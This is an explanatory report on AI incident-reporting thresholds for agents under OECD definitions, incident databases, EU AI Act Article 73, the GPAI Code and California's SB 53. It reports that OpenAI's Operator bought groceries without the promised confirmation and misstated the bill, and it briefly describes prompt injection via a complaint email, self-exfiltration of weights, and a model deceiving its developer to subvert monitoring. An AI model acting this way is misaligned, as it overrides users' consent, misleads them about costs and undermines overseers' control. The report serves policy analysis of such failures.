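# When an AI agent's error becomes a reportable incident

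## What error, malfunction, incident, hazard and near miss mean

AI incident reporting means telling a public authority or public database about events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Aviation and medical devices have long had such reporting systems. AI is only now getting them, and existing laws and databases differ on which events they cover. These differences are harder to ignore with AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code shell or a payment account. Agents make mistakes all the time, and most of those mistakes concern only the user.

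For example, in February 2025 the technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. As Fowler recounted in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), the agent found eggs for $5.99 on a grocery site with a $20 minimum order, then moved on to Instacart, where he had a credit card on file. There it bought a dozen for $13.19, though Fowler had not asked it to buy anything. Delivery, a tip and fees brought the bill to $31.43, which the agent misreported as $19.68. Operator was supposed to get the user's confirmation before any purchase, and OpenAI conceded that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

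Few people would want a regulator to investigate this. But if the agent had spent $31,000, or had bought unwanted groceries for forty thousand subscribers in one afternoon, the event might no longer be a matter only between a customer and a company. A reporting threshold, the condition an event must meet before someone is obliged to report it, separates the two kinds of event.

The egg purchase was an agent error, meaning an action or output that departs from what the user or operator wanted, whatever the consequence. It was also a malfunction, meaning a failure to perform as intended or as the provider has documented, because Operator skipped a confirmation step that OpenAI had promised. An error can occur without a malfunction, for example when a shop mistypes its own refund limit and an agent follows that limit exactly.

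The provider is the company that develops an AI system and places it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. OpenAI was Operator's provider. Fowler was a private user, so the egg case has no deployer in this sense.

### How an agent's errors differ from a chatbot's

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) adopts a European Union definition under which agents act autonomously, with little human involvement, "to fulfill goals rather than isolated tasks". Operator fits this definition. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, it reads web pages through screenshots and can do whatever a mouse and keyboard allow. However, marketing a system as an agent does not establish that it is one. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells the database's editors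 to look for systems that carry out consequential actions over several steps, and warns that access to tools alone does not make a system an agent.

The plainest difference is that an agent acts. During the same tests, Operator reported that Fowler could have an internet plan for $13 a month. The web page showed "-$13", a saving relative to the current bill, and Fowler caught the missing minus sign by looking at the browser window. A chatbot could have made the same mistake, and it would also have done no harm because a person would have had to act on the output first. In the Instacart case, no person intervened before Operator checked out. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, separates cases in which the agent acted from cases in which a human acted on its output. Even fetching a file counts as agent action if the request was consequential and no human choice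 intervened.

An agent's errors are also harder to describe than a chatbot's, which may involve only one question and one answer. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an agent's errors unfold through a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses. Fowler logged in to the grocery services so that Operator could compare prices, and only later realised that the logins also gave it access to his saved cards. He could reconstruct only some of what followed. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that investigators need activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools involved, little of which reaches a public database.

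Finally, one fault can run in thousands of places at once. Ezell and colleagues observe that a flaw in training or in the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model) can produce entire classes of incidents. Their example is an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. That model powered a chatbot, so the problem of scale isn't limited to agents, and Pustozerova and colleagues acknowledge that none of the differences they list is strictly unique to agents. The stakes change when these differences combine. If a faulty update reaches ten thousand copies of an agent, all of them can spend money or delete files before anyone reads their output.

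### Whose definition of an incident

Much of the later work starts from definitions that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, published in 2024. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

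- injury or other harm to people's health, including mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The definition of a serious AI incident covers the same kinds of harm as that of an AI incident but sets a higher threshold for each: death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible" disruption of infrastructure, serious violations of rights, and serious harm to property, communities or the environment. AI hazards, which include near misses, are events that "could plausibly lead to" an AI incident.

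Perset and Aranda count financial loss as harm to property, and their basic definition sets no minimum. Read literally, it makes the egg purchase an AI incident, though nowhere near a serious one. The definitions serve as a shared vocabulary. They don't require anyone to report anything, and each country decides which incidents and hazards to address. A definition that covers the egg purchase would be absurd as a legal trigger. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) uses the definitions as the basis for a reporting template of 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The OECD also runs a monitor that collects incidents and hazards from news articles, and it is based on the same definitions, according to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

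The AI Incident Database, a public collection maintained by the Responsible AI Collaborative, defines an incident differently, as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system is implicated. The editors use "alleged" because they record public claims without ruling on each one. Because the definition includes near harm, it covers some events that the OECD would classify as hazards. The database classifies harm that has yet to occur or be detected as an "issue". The editors also try to exclude what Atherton and McGregor call "ordinary friction", such as an outage that merely annoys people. They included the egg purchase as *Incident 1028*.

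A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), uses a definition that is broader on harm, because potential harm is enough, but narrower in other respects. The definition, reproduced in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), requires a sudden event, public knowledge of it, and some disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that "causes or potentially causes harm". Requiring public knowledge is sensible for a repository built on public material, but it could not serve as a legal trigger, because a duty to report is meant to reveal what the public does not yet know. The requirement that the event be sudden also fits badly with harm that builds up slowly.

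In aviation, according to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”*, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident is a case in which the risk of an accident rose substantially. An aviation incident is therefore closer to the OECD's hazard than to its incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" both for events that caused harm and for events that could have. Legislators have mostly avoided the general term. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" in Article 3(49) and California's SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident", but Sidhu and colleagues note that neither law defines "incident" on its own.

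### Four questions behind every threshold

The definitions differ in wording, but each has to settle the same four questions: whether harm occurred, how bad it was, whether the AI caused it, and whether the events count as one or many. A hypothetical agent that pays refunds for an online retailer can illustrate these questions. It reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order, decides whether the retailer owes money and sends the payment, without a clerk's involvement. A software company is the provider and the retailer is the deployer.

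How an agent's error is classified depends first on whether harm occurred. If an agent misreads a $40 order and approves a $4,000 refund, for example, the classification depends on what happens after the approval.

| What happens to the $4,000 | OECD terms (Perset and Aranda) | AI Incident Database (Atherton and McGregor) |
|---|---|---|
| The payment goes out and the retailer never recovers it | AI incident | Incident |
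| A bank employee notices and stops the payment | AI hazard | Incident, as near harm |
| The agent's built-in spending cap blocks the payment | AI hazard, if harm was still plausible | Usually not near harm |
| A tester finds the fault before launch | AI hazard | An issue, or outside the database |

Most people use "near miss" to mean an event that would have caused harm if a safeguard, a person or luck hadn't stopped it. An error stopped by the built-in cap fits that definition, but the database's editors generally require that something outside the system prevent the harm. Their guide counts a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power as near harm, but usually not a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down.

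It also matters who loses money. If an agent overpays, the retailer will find the loss in its accounts. But when an agent wrongly refuses refunds, the loss falls on customers, some of whom will give up, and the retailer's accounts will look slightly better than usual.

Severity is hard to define. A customer who waits an extra week for a $40 refund has little more than a grievance, but one who waits that long for $4,000 could miss a rent payment. Money can be paid back, and OECD's *Name it to tame it* includes reversibility, the number of people affected and the potential to recur among the dimensions of harm. Perset and Aranda call seriousness "highly context-dependent" and leave each jurisdiction to define it. Some authorities will require harm far more serious than any refund problem. NIST, the US standards agency, says in *AI Incident Management* that it plans guidance on AI misuse and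 malfunction that concentrates on harm to national security and public safety.

If an AI agent pays the wrong customer because it confused two order numbers, the AI plainly caused the loss. Causation is less clear when a person also contributes. For example, a fraudster might hide instructions in a complaint e-mail that the agent then follows, an attack known as prompt injection. Or the agent might only recommend refunds, and a tired clerk might approve every one. Atherton and McGregor apply a but-for test to such cases, under which the AI system counts as a cause if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. The fraud meets this test because the money would not have moved without the agent, even though the fraudster is to blame. The clerk's mistake meets it if the clerk would otherwise have refused the refund. A refund that arrives late because the bank's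 network went down does not meet it, even if an AI agent sent the refund.

Passing the test does not establish fault, which may lie with the provider, the deployer, the user or an attacker. The OECD's wording is at least as broad, because it covers harm from the "use" of a system as well as from its malfunction, and use includes misuse. A rule limited to malfunctions would not cover the error by the shop that mistyped its own refund limit.

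The hardest part of applying these definitions to agents is counting. Suppose the provider ships an update that makes the agent underpay every refund by $2. Forty retailers use the agent, and each refunds 1,250 customers before anyone notices. No customer loses more than $2, and each retailer that checks will find a discrepancy of $2,500. Together, 50,000 customers lose $100,000, and the provider may be the only party able to see the total.

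Perset and Aranda say that smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one, and they chose the phrase "series of events" to allow for this, but they do not say how to add the incidents up. The AI Incident Database has a category called a variant, for a separate event with the same system and similar causes and harms, which links related cases without totalling their losses. Sidhu and colleagues list as open problems whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm spread across separate deployments of the same model.

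The four answers interact, so a broad answer to one question can have no effect if the answer to another is narrow. A rule that covers near misses, but only where someone might have died, would never produce a report about the refund agent. If a rule covers any financial loss and treats each payment separately, it could produce 50,000 reports of a $2 error.

That second rule shows the problem with setting the reporting threshold too low. Companies spend effort producing trivial reports, and the authority receives too many to handle. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, raised this objection to a proposed US incident database in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). He warned that sweeping requirements would burden developers and deployers and might yield little useful information. If the threshold is too high, the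 authority misses the warnings. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, the nonprofit behind the proposal, told Bloomberg Government that the government typically learns of AI failures when the media writes about them. The egg purchase became public that way. The database's entry on it rests on a single report by the customer, a newspaper columnist.

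## What the EU AI Act makes providers of high-risk systems report

The European Union adopted its general law on AI, the AI Act, in June 2024. Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to a public authority, and Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by four kinds of harm. High-risk is a legal category for systems that do certain sensitive jobs, such as sorting job applications or scoring borrowers. A provider therefore has to report an agent's error under Article 73 only if the agent is a high-risk system and the error led to one of the four harms. Most coding and office agents are not high-risk systems. Amendments in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, so the reporting duty will probably have no practical effect before December 2027.

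### The four harms

Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

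The list closely follows the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, but it omits the OECD's requirement that violations of rights be serious. For every item on the list, the harm or breach must already have happened. The 2021 proposal for the Act also covered incidents that "might have led" to harm, but legislators dropped those words.

The Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported broad industry criticism of the resulting confusion. The main official attempt to clarify them is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, released for comment in September 2025.

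The Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance, and its examples include misclassifications, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. Almost any agent error fits that description. But providers must report an incident only when it leads to one of the four harms, so whether an error is reportable depends mostly on how the Commission interprets those harms.

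Its definition of serious harm to health draws on EU guidance on medical devices. Harm is serious if it threatens life, impairs a part or function of the body even temporarily, or puts someone in hospital or keeps them there longer. Needing treatment to prevent a life-threatening condition or an impairment also counts, as does a psychological illness that interferes with daily functioning. The threshold is fairly low, since one night in hospital is enough even if the patient recovers completely.

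The test for infrastructure is much stricter, because the disruption has to be irreversible as well as serious. The European Commission would treat a disruption as irreversible if, for example, it contaminates water or soil, requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, or disables a power substation that will take years to replace. If an agent that balances a power grid blacks out a city for three days before the supply is restored, the blackout doesn't qualify on this ground, although any deaths it caused would qualify on another. Data loss can also be irreversible, and the Commission mentions patient records, civil registries and financial transactions that nobody can reliably reconstruct. If an agent wiped a hospital's records, the loss would therefore meet the test only if the backups were gone too.

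The Commission considers property damage serious if the owner can no longer use the property as intended. The cost of the damage isn't decisive, but it should exceed 5% of the purchase price, which is €1,200 for a €24,000 delivery van. This relative threshold gives odd results at the extremes. An agent that ruins a €40 kettle exceeds it, but one that puts a €3 million machine out of action by causing €100,000 of damage does not. A footnote softens the threshold by asking providers to consider the scale, scope and monetary value of harm in general, and the draft also mentions effects on people's livelihoods.

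The 5% rule is hard to apply to the things that agents most often damage. A customer database has no obvious purchase price, and neither does a bank balance. The OECD counts financial loss as harm to property, but the Commission gives no example of a purely financial loss and doesn't say whether such a loss can qualify. The Commission refers to existing EU directives for environmental harm, under which the extent, duration and reversibility of the damage matter. Its list of environmental examples ends in a bracketed ellipsis, one of several places where the text is clearly unfinished.

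### When an AI system counts as the cause

The European Commission uses a but-for test, considering whether the harm, in its concrete form, would probably have occurred without the incident. This is much like the test that the AI Incident Database's editors apply.

The harm can also be indirect. The Commission gives four examples, and in each of them a person or organisation relies on what the AI system produced:

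- Software misreads a medical image, and a physician makes a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision that harms the patient.
- A system rates a patient as low risk, and a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find.
- A credit scoring system wrongly flags a person as unreliable, and the lender refuses a loan.
- A recruitment system discards well-qualified applicants because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the applications that remain.

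An agent can therefore be a cause of harm even if an employee made the final decision to approve its recommendation.

The Commission then narrows the test by counting causation only if people used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and only if the incident was not due to wrong and unexpected use or to unexpected user errors. The AI Incident Database's test has no such exception, and EU medical device law expressly counts user errors as incidents when the device's ergonomics contributed to them.

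It isn't always clear which user errors are unexpected. Clerks who approve hundreds of an agent's recommendations a day will predictably stop reading them closely, so a provider could hardly call their mistakes unexpected. The exclusion fits better if an administrator gives an agent a password that the documentation said to withhold. It doesn't clearly cover prompt injection, because the attacker is not a user in the ordinary sense, and the Commission gives no example of an attack. The provider first judges whether a user was to blame, and it has an interest in finding that one was.

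### One refused loan and ten thousand

The wrongly refused loan is hard to reconcile with a later passage on fundamental rights in the same draft. The European Commission argues for a narrow reading there, because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. It says providers should report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". The Charter is the EU's catalogue of fundamental rights.

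Suppose a scoring system wrongly flags an applicant as unreliable and a bank refuses her a €15,000 loan. The misclassification is an incident, and it caused the refusal, because the bank would otherwise have lent her the money. She isn't ill, no infrastructure has failed, and nothing she owns is damaged, so the incident could be reportable only as a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. If the system marked her down because her surname is common in a certain region, the refusal was probably discriminatory, but it affected only one person, so it was not on a large scale. If the system merely confused her with somebody else, it isn't obvious that anyone breached such an obligation, although she might have a complaint under data protection law. On a literal reading, the provider has nothing to report in either case.

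Now suppose the system wrongly turns down ten thousand people. If they all have surnames from the same region, the case matches one of the Commission's examples of a reportable infringement. It is less clear whether the provider must report if a faulty update scrambled everyone's income data and the system refused people more or less at random. The scale is large, but the link to a Charter right is weak.

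| Wrongful refusals | Why the system flagged the applicants | Did an incident cause the refusals? | Reportable under the draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It confused two people's records | Yes | No |
| 1 | It penalised a regional surname | Yes | No, unless one case is enough to show a pattern |
| 10,000 | An update scrambled income data | Yes | Unclear, because there may be no significant interference with a Charter right |
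| 10,000 | It penalised regional surnames | Yes | Yes |

The two passages don't strictly contradict each other, because one concerns cause and the other concerns harm. An event can meet the test for cause without meeting the test for harm. But the Commission uses the refused loan as an example of an incident indirectly leading to the serious harms in Article 3(49), so a compliance officer could reasonably conclude that one refused loan is reportable.

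It is also unclear whether "large scale" refers to how the system behaves or to how many people it has affected. The Commission's example, a scoring system that "excludes certain categories of persons", describes behaviour. Suppose a provider investigates a single complaint and discovers that its system penalises every surname from one region. That matches the example even if only ten people with those surnames have applied so far, so on that reading one complaint can lead to a report. If "large scale" refers to the number of victims, the provider can wait until that number is large, and the draft gives no figure.

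The Commission also does not explain whether to count victims separately for each deployer. If fifty banks each wrongly refuse two hundred people, the provider may be the only party able to see the total, as with the refund agent's $2 error.

The reading based on the system's behaviour seems better. The Commission's first stated purpose for the reporting duty is to create an early warning system for harmful patterns, and a report that arrives after ten thousand refusals is too late for that. The Act's wording also supports this reading, since the rights provision in Article 3(49) contains no requirement of scale. That requirement comes from the draft guidance, which cannot amend the Act.

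### Who reports, to whom and how fast

Emergency call triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so a hypothetical case can illustrate the procedure. An agent reads transcripts of emergency calls, ranks them by urgency and dispatches ambulances. One night it ranks a stroke as a minor complaint. The ambulance arrives ninety minutes late and the patient dies. The ambulance service is the deployer, and a software company is the provider.

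Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't respond within another 24 hours, the Commission considers it unreachable, and the provider's reporting duties pass to the deployer. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes have no such duty, because the Act doesn't treat them as deployers.

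artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* requires the provider to send the full report to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident occurred. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the AI system caused the incident or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. If someone has died, as in the ambulance case, the limit is 10 days and a suspected causal link is enough to require a report. The limit is two days for irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

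These deadlines are short for a company that has to reconstruct what an agent did, so Article 73 lets the provider submit an incomplete report first and a complete one later. The Commission recommends an initial report when, for example, nobody yet knows whether a disruption is irreversible.

It is less clear when the reporting period starts. Article 73 counts from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If the ambulance service waits a week to call the software company, the company might have only three days left to report. The Commission's summary of the deadlines mentions only the provider's awareness, but its passage on infrastructure refers to "provider/deployer". The final guidance would have to settle this, since the two possible start dates can differ by most of the time allowed.

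The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement". Article 3(61) defines this as an act or omission that breaks EU law protecting individuals' interests and meets one of two further conditions:

- It has harmed, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people in at least two member states other than the one where it originated or where the responsible company is based.
- The same operator commits it at the same time in at least three member states, with common features such as the same unlawful practice, and it harms or is likely to harm people's collective interests.

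Of the reporting rules, the definition of a widespread infringement comes closest to adding up related events in different countries. But the European Commission reads it as applying only to events that are already serious incidents. On this reading, the definition shortens the deadline for some reports but does not make any more events reportable. If an agent cheats people of €2 each in twenty countries, for example, the number of countries does not make the infringement serious enough to report under Article 73.

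After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes without first informing the authorities. After the patient's death, the software company's engineers would naturally want to rewrite the agent's instructions within the hour, which might destroy the configuration that produced the error. The Commission lists software updates, configuration changes and modified log files among the alterations to watch for. The company can still fix the agent quickly if it tells the authority first, perhaps in the initial report.

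Even a careful provider may lack the records it needs to report an incident. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act requires logs throughout a high-risk system's lifetime but doesn't specify that they must cover tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or tasks it delegates to other agents. Providers and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, but an attacker who gradually corrupts an agent's memory might go unnoticed for longer.

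The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. It must also notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident, and if the report concerns fundamental rights, it must inform the national bodies that protect them. Article 73 doesn't require anyone to publish the reports.

### Which agents are covered

These reporting rules apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists scoring exams, sorting CVs, deciding who can get a loan, and operating safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk uses. Annex III of the Act names some high-risk uses. Others involve AI inside products, such as lifts and medical devices, that the EU safety laws listed in Annex I already regulate.

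Whether a system falls under the Annex III list depends on the purpose for which the provider intends it. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system whose intended purpose matches none of the listed uses cannot be high-risk under the list. Providers also have to assess a complex or agentic system as a whole. If a company builds a recruitment agent from one component that reads CVs, another that ranks them and a third that sends rejections, it can't treat each as a separate, harmless tool.

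Most coding and office agents are not on the list, so they do not meet the first condition for reporting under Article 73, however severe the incident. Article 73 would not require a provider to report that its coding agent deleted a company's production database, even if the company lost €20 million, or that its office agent sent confidential contracts to a competitor. Operator's egg purchase and the hypothetical refund agent are also outside Article 73. Article 55 places a different duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models.

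A general-purpose agent can become high-risk when someone changes what it is used for. If an employer sets up an office agent to screen job applicants, the employer changes the agent's intended purpose and can become its provider under Article 25. The reporting duty then falls on the employer, which may know little about how the agent works. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must cooperate with the new one and inform it of the system's known limitations and failure modes. But the original provider does not have to do this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and many providers will have good reason to include that in their terms.

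A system for a listed use can fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, but the provider must document that assessment before launch. The 2026 amendments also narrowed the category for AI inside regulated products. An agent that only assists users, improves efficiency or adds convenience is no longer a "safety component" unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For instance, an assistant in a lift that chats with passengers would normally be exempt, but one that can override the brakes would not.

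### Sectors that already have reporting duties

Providers of some high-risk systems have to report only fundamental rights infringements. Article 73(9) applies this limit to Annex III systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, and Article 73(10) applies it to medical devices. The aim is to avoid two reports of the same event.

The European Commission gives examples from finance, where companies report major IT failures under a law called DORA. In one, a model uses postcodes and so systematically rejects loan applicants from minority neighbourhoods. In another, an insurer's tool infers from pharmacy purchases which customers have hereditary conditions and raises their premiums. For critical infrastructure, the Commission describes a system that decides where to cut power during a shortage and repeatedly cuts off poorer areas because it uses a stand-in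 for household income.

Because of these exceptions, none of the Commission's four examples of indirect harm shows harm to a single person that a provider would clearly have to report under Article 73. Two involve software that interprets medical images or estimates a patient's risk. Such software will often be a medical device, and providers then report any harm to health under the device rules instead of the AI Act. The other two, the refused loan and the rejected job applicants, would be reportable only as breaches of fundamental rights, which must meet the requirement of scale.

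The Commission is inconsistent about infrastructure. It first says that a disruption reportable under the EU's cybersecurity directive (NIS2) should also count as a serious incident under the AI Act if it is irreversible and an AI system caused it. Later it says that providers of AI systems for critical infrastructure need to report only incidents involving fundamental rights, because NIS2 and a related directive already cover the sector. If the later passage is right, the infrastructure harm in Article 3(49) would rarely lead to a report.

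The Act's exemption is narrower than the one in that passage. Article 73(9) exempts providers "that are subject to" equivalent duties, which depends on the company as well as the sector. A power company that develops its own grid-balancing agent has such duties. A software firm that sells the same agent to power companies may not have them, and if it doesn't, the Act's wording would still require it to report an irreversible disruption.

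Article 73 does not apply to AI in cars, aircraft and ships, because separate safety laws govern those products. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into this group and require the Commission to write equivalents of several AI Act provisions, including Article 73, into the machinery rules. For other regulated products, such as lifts and toys, a provider may have to report the same event under both the AI Act and the product's own rules. The Commission has promised to explain how the two sets of rules fit together.

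### When the duty starts

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both Article 73 and the rules for Annex III systems. By 2025 it was clear that the technical standards would be late and that many national authorities would not be ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) therefore postponed the high-risk rules. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), six days before the original date. The new dates are:

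- 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, such as CV screening and credit scoring;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I.

The Omnibus did not change the start date of Article 73, which is in a different chapter of the Act. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore describe it as applying from 2 August 2026. Taken alone, that date would mean providers have had to report serious incidents since then.

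But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, has been postponed. So has Article 26, which requires deployers to inform the provider. The amended Article 111(2) also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates, unless public authorities use them or their design changes significantly afterwards. Every high-risk system on sale in December 2026 will have reached the market before those dates.

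The most sensible reading is that Article 73 formally applies but requires no provider to report anything until December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's treatment of machinery supports this. They wanted the machinery equivalent of Article 73 to apply by August 2028, along with the other high-risk rules, and described that date as a way to avoid a legal gap.

The exemption for older systems may last well beyond 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a provider that lawfully places one unit on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model with no additional obligations, provided the design doesn't change. A company could launch a recruitment agent in November 2027 and not have to file reports about it for years. The exemption will probably matter less for agents than for other software, because agent providers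 often replace the underlying model, and a replacement could well count as a significant design change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### Who will receive the reports

The Omnibus also amended Article 75 so that some providers will report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, instead of national authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes this as part of a wider centralisation of enforcement. The AI Office is responsible for systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system. It is also responsible for AI systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

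If OpenAI sold a recruitment agent built on its own model, it would report a serious incident to the AI Office. A start-up that built a similar agent on OpenAI's model would report to the authority in the country where the incident happened. The exceptions are AI in Annex I products and critical infrastructure; some systems from law enforcement, border authorities and financial institutions; and systems used in the administration of justice. These stay with national authorities unless they belong to a very large platform or search engine.

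The deadlines and the duty to investigate are the same in both cases. The AI Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority in the provider's home country. But independent deployers remain under national supervision, so an employer and a provider could notify different authorities about the same failure. Someone would then have to recognise that both notifications describe one event. The Commission should eventually hear about both, because national authorities must forward every serious incident to it.

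The AI Office can spot patterns more easily than national authorities can. If one provider's agent makes the same discriminatory error in twelve countries, the AI Office receives all the reports. If a start-up's agent makes the same error, twelve national authorities might each receive one report, and the pattern would become visible only after they had passed the reports on.

Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance on these reporting duties by 2 August 2025, but the draft came out on 26 September, with comments open until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026. The Commission's page still offers only the draft, which predates the Omnibus. The draft still lists machinery among the products subject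 to Article 73 and does not cover the reports about high-risk systems that will now go to the AI Office.

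## What rules for the most capable models count as reportable

Article 73 depends on what an AI system is used for, so it doesn't cover most coding and office agents. The AI Act's other reporting duty, in Article 55(1)(c), depends on the underlying model. It applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models that rival the most advanced ones and could do damage across the EU market. If a coding agent built on such a model deletes a company's production database, the model's provider has to report the deletion if it was a serious incident, even though coding is not a high-risk use.

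According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), this duty already applies to new models released from 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. California and New York have passed laws that require similar companies to report a very different set of events.

### The EU's duty for model providers

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers to document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, but it sets no fixed deadline. A recital refers to incidents caused by a model's "development or use", so harm from an unreleased model could count too.

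The deadlines come from Commitment 9 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. The Code is voluntary. A provider that doesn't sign it still has the duty in Article 55 but can show compliance another way.

The Code adopts the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, so the four harms in Article 3(49) apply to models too, and it is equally unclear whether a purely financial loss counts as harm to property. The causal question is instead whether the involvement of the provider's model led to the harm, directly or indirectly. Suppose a start-up builds a scheduling agent on another company's model, and the agent cancels a patient's dialysis appointments. If the patient ends up in hospital, that is serious harm to health, and the model provider must report the incident if it reasonably suspects that its model contributed, even if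 it has never heard of the patient.

Signatories must send an initial report within the same deadlines as in Article 73: two days for irreversible infrastructure disruption, 10 for a death and 15 for the other harms. The Code adds a five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters needed to run a copy of it).

The period starts when the signatory learns that its model was involved. If the model provider reads about the dialysis patient in March but learns only in May that the agent used its model, the 15 days start in May. To make such delays less likely, signatories promise to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They also promise to tell users and downstream companies about any direct channels for reporting incidents.

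The five-day limit is hard to reconcile with the definition of a serious incident, because a cybersecurity breach is not one of the four harms. For example, an agent inside an AI company might copy its own weights to an outside server, which the Code calls "self-exfiltration", without anyone being hurt. On a narrow reading, the copying is not a serious incident, and the five-day limit only speeds up reports of breaches that also cause one of the four harms. On a broader reading, signatories have promised to report the breach itself.

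The broader reading fits the text better, because the Code lists the breach alongside death and infrastructure disruption as a result that must be reported. A voluntary code can also go further than the law. On this reading, the five-day rule is a pre-harm trigger, a reporting condition that applies when a specified event happens, even if no harm has followed. However, the Code gives priority to the Act's definitions when the two conflict, so a signatory could defend the narrow reading.

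The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution and must add a root cause analysis, including the inputs and outputs that led to the harm and any safeguards that failed.

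An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The signatory makes that judgment first, and it must provide updates every four weeks until the case closes. If several similar serious incidents happen within the reporting period, the signatory may combine them in one report. Each incident must be serious on its own, so this option doesn't make smaller errors reportable.

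A near miss doesn't require an incident report, although the final report on a serious incident must include any related patterns, such as aggregate data on near misses. A near miss can also oblige a signatory to update its Model Report, the safety document it gives the AI Office when it releases a model, but only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the event materially undermined its case for accepting the model's risks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an update is the quickest way for the AI Office to learn of a near miss.

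### California's four triggers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to "frontier" models, the industry's term for the most capable ones. It defines them as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained or begun training such a model is a frontier developer and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Companies that only use the models do not have to report.

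Any of four events is a critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, under conditions discussed below.

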